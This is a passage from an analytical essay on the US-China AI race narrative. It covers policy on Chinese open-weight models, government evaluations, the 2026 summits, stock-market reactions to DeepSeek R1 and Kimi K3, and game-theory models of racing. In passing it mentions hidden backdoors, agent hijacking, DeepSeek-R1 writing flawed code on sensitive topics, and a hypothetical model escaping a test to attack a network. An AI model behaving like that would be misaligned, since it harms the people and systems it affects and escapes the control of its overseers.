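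Abiri finds a similar process in China. The government's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in secret. But the change shows that a government can loosen rules that slow its companies while keeping those that protect its power.

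### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

The idea of keeping Chinese models out of the United States predates summer 2026. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026, Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

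Officials believed the race story and had prepared the decision, but trade diplomacy stopped them. This is some of the clearest evidence of the limits of the story's influence.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Using Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimated a lead of about five months. But people in Washington had to react before careful estimates were available, and the administration again discussed ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, including procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings.

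Chinese state media and American critics described the proposed US ban on Chinese AI models differently. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who attributed the proposal to fear of losing a technological monopoly. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that American critics said a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies at home. Uko adds that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights and run them privately.

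The Entity List is also a poor tool for this purpose because it restricts what Americans may export to a company but does not in itself forbid them to use that company's software. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, notes that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built its models into their products. A listing would mostly have punished the Chinese developers, which may have been the aim.

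### CAISI's results and Khanna's letter

CAISI's evaluations could have provided evidence for this debate, but politicians presented them selectively. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of DeepSeek's models cannot show whether all foreign AI is dangerous. The US government wants other countries to buy American products, which gives it a reason to make the broader claim.

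Democrats used the results too. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He quoted the British and American finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but left out the same assessment's finding that the model was much worse at such attacks than the best American ones. Without the second finding, the threat looks urgent rather than manageable.

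Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing what it knew about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told CAISI to study whether these models followed Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies, and why it had reportedly been blocked from publishing some assessments.

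He also pointed to turnover in CAISI's leadership. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. In his letter, Khanna says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him.

CAISI published less about Chinese propaganda. If the race story controlled it, one would expect it to publish more, because such findings embarrass a rival. The administration may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing before the September summit, as it had when it held back the June listings. Its hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part, or CAISI may have lacked the leadership and money to do everything. Khanna's letter does not provide enough evidence to choose among these explanations, but any of them would make CAISI's choice of topics a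 poor guide to which risks matter most.

### The case for routine testing

The Just Security essay argues that the US government should test every important Chinese model and publish the results before it restricts anything. According to the essay, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department held the results for months. The assessment of Kimi K3 took only days to reach the public. The essay estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year, a small sum for the government.

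Testing would lead to voluntary standards for all models, Chinese or American, covering hidden backdoors and how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. Cloud companies could adopt these standards and government buyers could require them. The Commerce Department could then restrict models that failed, using the same powers it used to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

Published tests would help separate real dangers from suspicion of China. For example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Communist Party considers sensitive. A software company can check for this specific problem. By contrast, the fear that a model will send data to Beijing does not apply if a company runs the downloaded weights on its own computers.

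The essay is not neutral, however. It predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, and it calls on the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". Businesses abroad may suspect that an agency with that aim would design the tests so that Chinese models fail. The government could reduce this suspicion by running the same published tests on American open-weight models and letting allied countries repeat them.

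*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither listed the companies over distillation nor issued a general policy on it. Washington was relying on narrower measures, such as procurement bans and support for American open-weight models. The wish for cheap software and calm relations with Beijing had again outweighed the demand for a general ban.

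### Chinese chips and open weights

China began supporting its domestic chip industry long before the American controls. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and the State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in its 2017 AI plan. Foreign pressure helps to explain the "unconventional measures" in the 2026 five-year plan, but it can't explain why China wanted its own chips.

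The H200 is a better test, because if American restrictions were the only reason to use Chinese chips, companies in China should have bought many H200s once Washington allowed it. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As an American official, Bessent has an interest in making the sales look harmless, but Kessler's testimony that exports were small supports him.

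Chinese developers clearly still want Nvidia chips, since they have rented them abroad and bought them from smugglers. Their government most likely discouraged legal purchases to protect demand for domestic chips. It had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, about two weeks after the United States allowed sales to resume.

This policy makes sense even to an official who prefers American chips, because Washington changed its position four times between April 2025 and November 2026. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so it is risky to build one around a supplier that may become unavailable. The two countries' decisions have reinforced each other, since unpredictable American policy makes self-reliance more attractive to China, and Chinese progress then gives Americans a reason for new controls.

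Foreign pressure explains less about open-weight releases. Meta released its Llama 2 model with open weights in July 2023, and Alibaba did the same with its first Qwen models a few weeks later. Liang said in 2024 that openness earned a company respect and attracted talented people, and neither motive requires a foreign threat. Open weights are also good marketing for a company that foreigners distrust, because a customer in Berlin can run the model without sending data to China. A shortage of chips makes open release more attractive still, because customers supply their own compute.

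The State Council's description of AI as an "international public good" fits these releases, but it came two years after they began. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 suggests a commercial motive. Companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially. Chinese leaders may have encouraged open releases, but no public document shows that they ordered them.

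### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December. The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the new chip rule, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes it as warm.

The most concrete results on AI came from the Washington summit, where the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. They described the talks differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted Trump's preferred term. The official Chinese list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*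 (People's Daily, 2026), calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and never mentions superintelligence. American readers could therefore think the talks were about the ultimate prize in AI, while Chinese readers could think they were about a useful technology with some risks.

The American story of an AI race made it hard to reach an agreement that would slow American companies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

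Trump could still accept measures that did not affect who was ahead. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition". Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons.

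In describing the new agreement, Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", but later said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. Under the second version, an officer could approve an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Xi could easily call for cooperation because his government does not publicly describe AI as a race that China must win. This also lets Chinese officials blame the United States for the rivalry. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations warned about military AI while complaining that "a certain developed country" was obstructing other countries' technology. Xi's call for human control is also consistent with strict political control of AI at home, so it does not show that he would accept foreign inspectors or limits on Chinese models.

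The incident channel will be hard to judge until one side uses it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company's model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the warning would also reveal that the company had lost control of its model, which governments in a race prefer to keep secret from rivals.

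## How the stories enter investment decisions

Governments and investors seldom reveal how much a national story influenced a decision, but share prices show which companies' shares investors sold and when. If they sold because they thought China was overtaking America, American shares should have fallen and Chinese ones risen. If they sold because they thought AI would need fewer chips, shares in chip companies should have fallen wherever the companies were based. Investors reacted strongly to two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, and sold shares in different companies each time.

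### 27 January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, along with a technical report that gave the training cost. R1, the reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost $593 billion in value, a one-day Wall Street record according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. An investor who saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth only half its price would have marked it down by about as much, so the fall could have happened without investors expecting chip sales to collapse.

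The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* lists other companies whose shares fell that day. The American chip designers Marvell and Broadcom lost 19.1 and 17.4 per cent, the Japanese investor SoftBank 8.3 per cent and ASML 7 per cent. Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, lost only 2.1 per cent. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports, under a subheading about "Western AI dominance", that electricity companies fell too. Yet shares rose in Meta, an American company that buys chips and could save money if AI needed fewer of them. The pattern fits a fear about demand for computing better than a fear about America. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so investors who expected DeepSeek to undercut them could not sell shares in them.

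Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) reported that Nvidia was up 2 per cent in choppy trading on Tuesday. By Thursday's close the company was worth more than $3 trillion again, according to Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025), up from about $2.9 trillion on Monday evening. It was still well below its earlier value, because recovering from a 17 per cent loss requires a gain of about 20 per cent.

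### Why a December paper moved prices in January

Investors are supposed to react quickly to public information, and specialists had noticed V3's low cost at once. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) to train Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek had published its report the day after Christmas, when much of the Western AI industry was on holiday.

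R1 then added real news by showing that DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, but this doesn't explain why the market took a week to react. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1's release and its "market recognition" as separate events.

*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart that week. People who never read technical reports therefore heard of the company. On 24 January, a Brooklyn blogger, Jeffrey Emanuel, published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, he saw 35 people reading it the next day, before investors with millions of followers shared it. The Felder Report quotes his claim that DeepSeek had matched its rivals at about one forty-fifth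 of the compute cost, though the comparison with Llama gives one eleventh. His figure suggested that the industry had bought far too many chips, and he used this engineering result to give advice about Nvidia's shares. The timing is consistent with his post contributing to the fall in Nvidia's share price, but nobody can tell how many sellers had read it.

DeepSeek's nationality probably added to the shock. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, note that a month before R1, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which did at least as well on the few benchmarks Google reported but received "none of the hype". They blame Google's marketing, but also call R1 "a Chinese surprise". An investor worried only about demand for chips should have cared about Google's model too. The comparison is imperfect because Google published neither a training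 cost nor the weights, and it designs its own AI chips, so its model was weaker evidence of what others would need to buy from Nvidia.

### What $5.576 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices the final training run at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
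| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible, though many people doubted it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the computation needed for training from the model's size and the amount of text, and finds the reported hours "if anything high". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

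As DeepSeek acknowledged, the total leaves out earlier research and experiments, among other costs of producing R1:

- **Experiments.** Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* guesses that they took two to four times as much compute as the final run.
- **Chips and data centres.** Patel and colleagues estimate about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them, although DeepSeek shared the servers with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.
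- **Staff.** The V3 report has 139 technical authors.
- **R1's reasoning training.** Epoch AI estimates about $1 million. DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year. An American open model shows the same gap between the cost of a training run and the cost of the whole project. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates the model's main training cost at $2.75 million, also at $2 per GPU-hour, but explains that pre-training hours exclude later training and repeated testing.

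Patel and colleagues call the headline figure of $5.6 million "wrong", while Epoch AI finds no evidence that DeepSeek under-reported its costs. Both can be right, because the figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run but far too low for the cost of building a company that can do it.

Even cost comparisons between final training runs can be misleading. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites Stanford HAI's estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure. But Meta used only 11 times as many GPU-hours, which would have cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Most of the apparent dollar difference therefore comes from the assumed price per GPU-hour.

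Some of the remaining difference was ordinary progress. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that each year developers need only a quarter of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken about one-eleventh as much compute by the time V3 was released 21 months later.

### Fewer chips or more AI

If DeepSeek really did make AI much cheaper, Nvidia might sell fewer chips because each task needs less computing, or more chips because people use AI for many more tasks. The second possibility is called the *Jevons paradox*, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

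Which effect wins depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose AI becomes k times more efficient, its price falls by the same factor, and use grows by kᵉ, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each use needs only 1/k as much compute, so

change in total compute = kᵉ⁻¹

If efficiency rises tenfold and e is 0.5, use grows about threefold and total compute falls by two-thirds. If e is 1.5, use grows about 32-fold and total compute triples. Nobody in January 2025 knew the value of e for AI, so investors who agreed on every fact about DeepSeek could still disagree about Nvidia. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) argued on the day of the crash that DeepSeek might not be the danger to Nvidia that many assumed. Patel and colleagues thought people exaggerated the Jevons paradox but considered it "closer to reality" than a glut, since DeepSeek's models were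 already affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

The formula also assumes that DeepSeek's low prices reflected low costs. Epoch AI attributes most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one. If so, R1 threatened OpenAI's profits more than Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia's revenue kept growing, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, Taboga reports. On OpenRouter, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over that period, the amount of text processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold, even though their share of the traffic fell from 64 to 23 per cent.

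Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures refute the prediction that demand for chips would fall, but they don't show that lower prices caused the growth. Models also improved greatly in those 18 months, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so demand might have risen sharply even at the old prices.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, investors reacted at once. Taboga compares the two episodes:

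| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but in July 2026 the biggest losers in the table were Chinese. If investors had been betting on China against America, Zhipu should have risen.

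Taboga attributes the difference to price. Moonshot did not price K3 cheaply. Running the Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, but only $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 therefore gave customers another supplier near the frontier at roughly the usual price. That hurts companies that mainly sell access to a similar model. Zhipu and MiniMax fit that description more than Alibaba, which also has retail and cloud businesses.

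This explanation is convincing but untested. Shares in small, young companies usually swing more than Alibaba's. Company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came on the same days, and Taboga does not try to separate these effects.

Many people nevertheless applied the DeepSeek story to K3. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) repeats the company's claim to rival the best American models "at a fraction of the cost". InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that investors feared cheap Chinese models would reduce the need for expensive chips. The main share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan, both large chip producers, closed more than 6 per cent lower on 17 July (*US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns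 over Chinese AI advances*, 2026). Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, which does not suggest an oversupply of chips.

Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 per cent on the following Monday because investors expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on infrastructure. Investors thus treated the same model as a reason to expect less spending on Nvidia's chips and more on SMIC's. These expectations can be consistent if export controls keep Chinese developers from buying American chips, but each also matches a familiar national story.

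Estimates for private companies were much less reliable. An analyst at the trading firm IG said K3 had cut valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. Taboga found that futures linked to the two companies on cryptocurrency exchanges fell by 5 per cent and 1.8 per cent. Both accounts could be right over the same days only if the two companies were together worth more than $6 trillion.

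The larger fall in Nvidia's shares followed R1, the less useful model. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They wrote that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, by contrast, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

### What a three-month lead is worth

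A week after K3 appeared, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's latest figure for the gap and its doubts about how long the US lead would last. Investors cannot use a gap of 6 per cent, or three months, to value a company's shares unless they know what customers will do when a rival catches up.

Suppose a developer replaces its best model once a year. The model earns $2 billion a month in profit while it leads, which it does for L months. After a rival catches up, the developer keeps a share r of that monthly profit. Over the year it earns, in billions of dollars,

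profit = 2L + 2r(12 − L)

| Profit kept after a rival catches up | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Half | $13.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 90 per cent | $21.8 billion | $22.2 billion | $22.8 billion |

If the model cost $10 billion to develop, a company that keeps nothing loses $4 billion with a three-month lead and makes $2 billion with a six-month one. A company that keeps 90 per cent makes about $12 billion either way, so it can almost ignore the ranking.

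Taboga gives reasons to expect a high r. Customers buy a service that includes software tools, reliable servers, legal guarantees and connections to their own systems, none of which come with downloaded weights. In mid-2025, closed models still processed about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23.

Customers' loyalty to an AI supplier has limits. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. According to InternetUA, the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for simpler ones. A supplier can therefore keep a customer and still lose much of the work.

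### Funds and listings

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* before founding his investment fund. It forecast that AI would need enormous amounts of compute and electricity, which gives an investor reason to buy shares in chipmakers, data centres and power companies. Shares of this kind fell on 27 January 2025, but someone who believed the forecast could have treated the crash as a chance to buy, because cheaper training would bring AGI closer.

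His argument about beating China to superintelligence is much harder to invest in. If he is right, even a three-month lead would be extremely valuable, but a government that gained a decisive strategic advantage might not let shareholders keep the profits.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which let investors invest directly in Chinese AI model developers. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 strengthened the case that China was catching up, but Zhipu's shares fell by more than a third in two days. An investor could have been right about China's progress and still lost money by holding Zhipu.

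Taboga notes that Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million. A story about China's rise supports only the expectation that Moonshot will grow very quickly, but a buyer at that price also needs it to keep its customers when the next Chinese model appears and to find enough chips to serve them.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its accusations of distillation matter to anyone valuing those shares. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, Chinese developers may struggle to overtake Anthropic, but they can also copy some of what it spends billions to develop.

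Taboga offers one reason to expect the copies to fall short. A model that has only imitated another may not know how to recover once it makes a different move from its teacher. If it has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 per cent in a ten-step task and 63 per cent in a hundred-step one. Anthropic's income from long agent tasks would then be safer than its income from short answers. But Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes. Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, so this protection may already be weak.

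### Where nationality matters to investors

Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends less on its nationality than on what it sells besides a model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, separately examines how American government bond yields moved around 47 model releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Among open models, Björkegren finds no meaningful difference between those from Chinese developers and those from others.

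This supports the view that investors care more about how a company sells its model than where it comes from. However, the sample included only two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so the test could easily miss an effect on particular companies.

A developer's nationality can still affect profits through the law and customers' trust. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A bank may also avoid sending data to a Chinese provider because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. These obstacles reduce what Moonshot can earn from its own service, but they affect an American cloud company that runs Moonshot's open weights on its own servers much less.

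## Whether talk of a race can bring one about

A government that wrongly believes a rival is racing may never discover its mistake, because the rival can see its preparations and start racing too. The belief then looks correct, although it was false when the government first acted on it. An investor who wrongly expects chip sales to collapse, by contrast, learns of the error when Nvidia reports its revenue.

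In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race talk from those of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues), and he found that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the race story are in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

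The argument that such a fiction could come true has four steps:

1. Leaders in one country believe that a rival is racing for a decisive lead, which is false or exaggerated.
2. They start racing themselves, by spending more, dropping safety rules and keeping more secrets.
3. The rival's leaders feel threatened and start racing as well.
4. The first country's leaders take this as proof that they were right.

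Many American leaders have taken the first step by describing a Chinese race to AGI for which there is little public evidence. The second step is only partly complete. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which a government determined to win such a race would hardly have done.

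The third step has the least evidence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is one conversation, but it suggests that race talk could help bring about a race by weakening the people in the rival country who favour restraint. The Chinese government's growing interest in general AI is weaker evidence, because the success of ChatGPT could explain it equally well.

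White House adviser David Sacks's response to DeepSeek's release of R1 is an example of the fourth step. He said the model showed that "the race was very competitive" and that President Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. R1 showed that America had a capable competitor, but not that the Chinese government was racing to AGI.

### A game with two players

Two countries can race even when both would gain more by stopping. The blog of AI Impacts, a research group, compares this to a person who risks your family's lives to win a chess championship. You would want to know whether the championship was real before accepting the risk.

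Game theory is one way to check whether talk of a race can cause one. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one country gains in each case, on an invented scale.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks the rival will race with probability p, it can expect

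holding back: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

racing: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Holding back has the higher expected value only if p is below one third. A country that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will race expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If a report then persuades its leaders that the chance is 50 per cent, they expect 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so they race, even though nothing about the rival has changed. If the rival's leaders reason in the same way, both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

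Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or *stag hunt*. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. In either case, neither country gains by changing course alone.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is always more than the 4 − 4p from restraint. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. The story about the rival makes no difference here, because a country would race even if it didn't believe the story.

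The story also makes no difference if the rival is certain to race, because p is then 1 and racing is the better choice in both games. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes this as the more common position among Americans who favour racing, who say China would race whatever the United States did.

However, a story can affect the gains as well as the probabilities. Leaders who come to see a rival as an enemy may value beating it more, so that the gain from racing alone rises from 3 to 5. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when two countries are moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but when they are very hostile and the gap is small, it is willing to cut corners for a chance of getting ahead. Chinese developers are only months behind, so in this model hostile language could be dangerous even if everyone knew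 exactly how good Chinese AI was.

### Which game the two camps think they are playing

People who want a treaty mostly think the world resembles the first game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for that conclusion from its opponents' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if the builders lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

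In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0 (reading their table in the order that fits their text). With these numbers, a country should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing. This is a problem for the argument that race talk is self-fulfilling, because the more leaders fear a race, the harder it is to talk them into one. Race talk is most dangerous among leaders who think winning would be valuable and do not see racing as risky.

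*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, works out how much danger is needed. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a catastrophe, and q the chance that building superintelligence causes one. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero if nobody builds. The game is therefore a trust dilemma when

q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q must be above 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The harm of losing to China does not appear in the formula, so fear of defeat alone cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. One reader objected that leaders may not weigh these outcomes as their countries would. An ageing leader, for instance, might accept a much larger risk in the hope that superintelligence would save their life.

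The other camp thinks the world resembles the second game. The same essay quotes Hunter Ash as an example: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this view as a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always loses security, largely because there is no term for a disaster that would harm both countries. The paper's stated reason for omitting one is that the threat of defeat is immediate, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future.

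*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), does include the risks. In its model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Both are more likely to choose the faster pace when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. It also gives both countries the same information and beliefs, so it cannot show what happens when a false story misleads only one of them.

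Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether both governments know it. Even a modest risk can change the result. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option would earn 68 points each if there were no risk of disaster, while two who always choose the safe option would earn 59 each. The safe pair do better once a player's chance of losing everything passes about 13 per cent. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks to the game could make cooperation possible.

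### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. A year after the test, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, as it probably had about four.

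People in both the United States and the Soviet Union gained from the high estimates. The US Air Force, which tended to give the highest ones, wanted more missiles and bombers, and aerospace companies wanted to build them. John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which frightened his enemies at very little cost.

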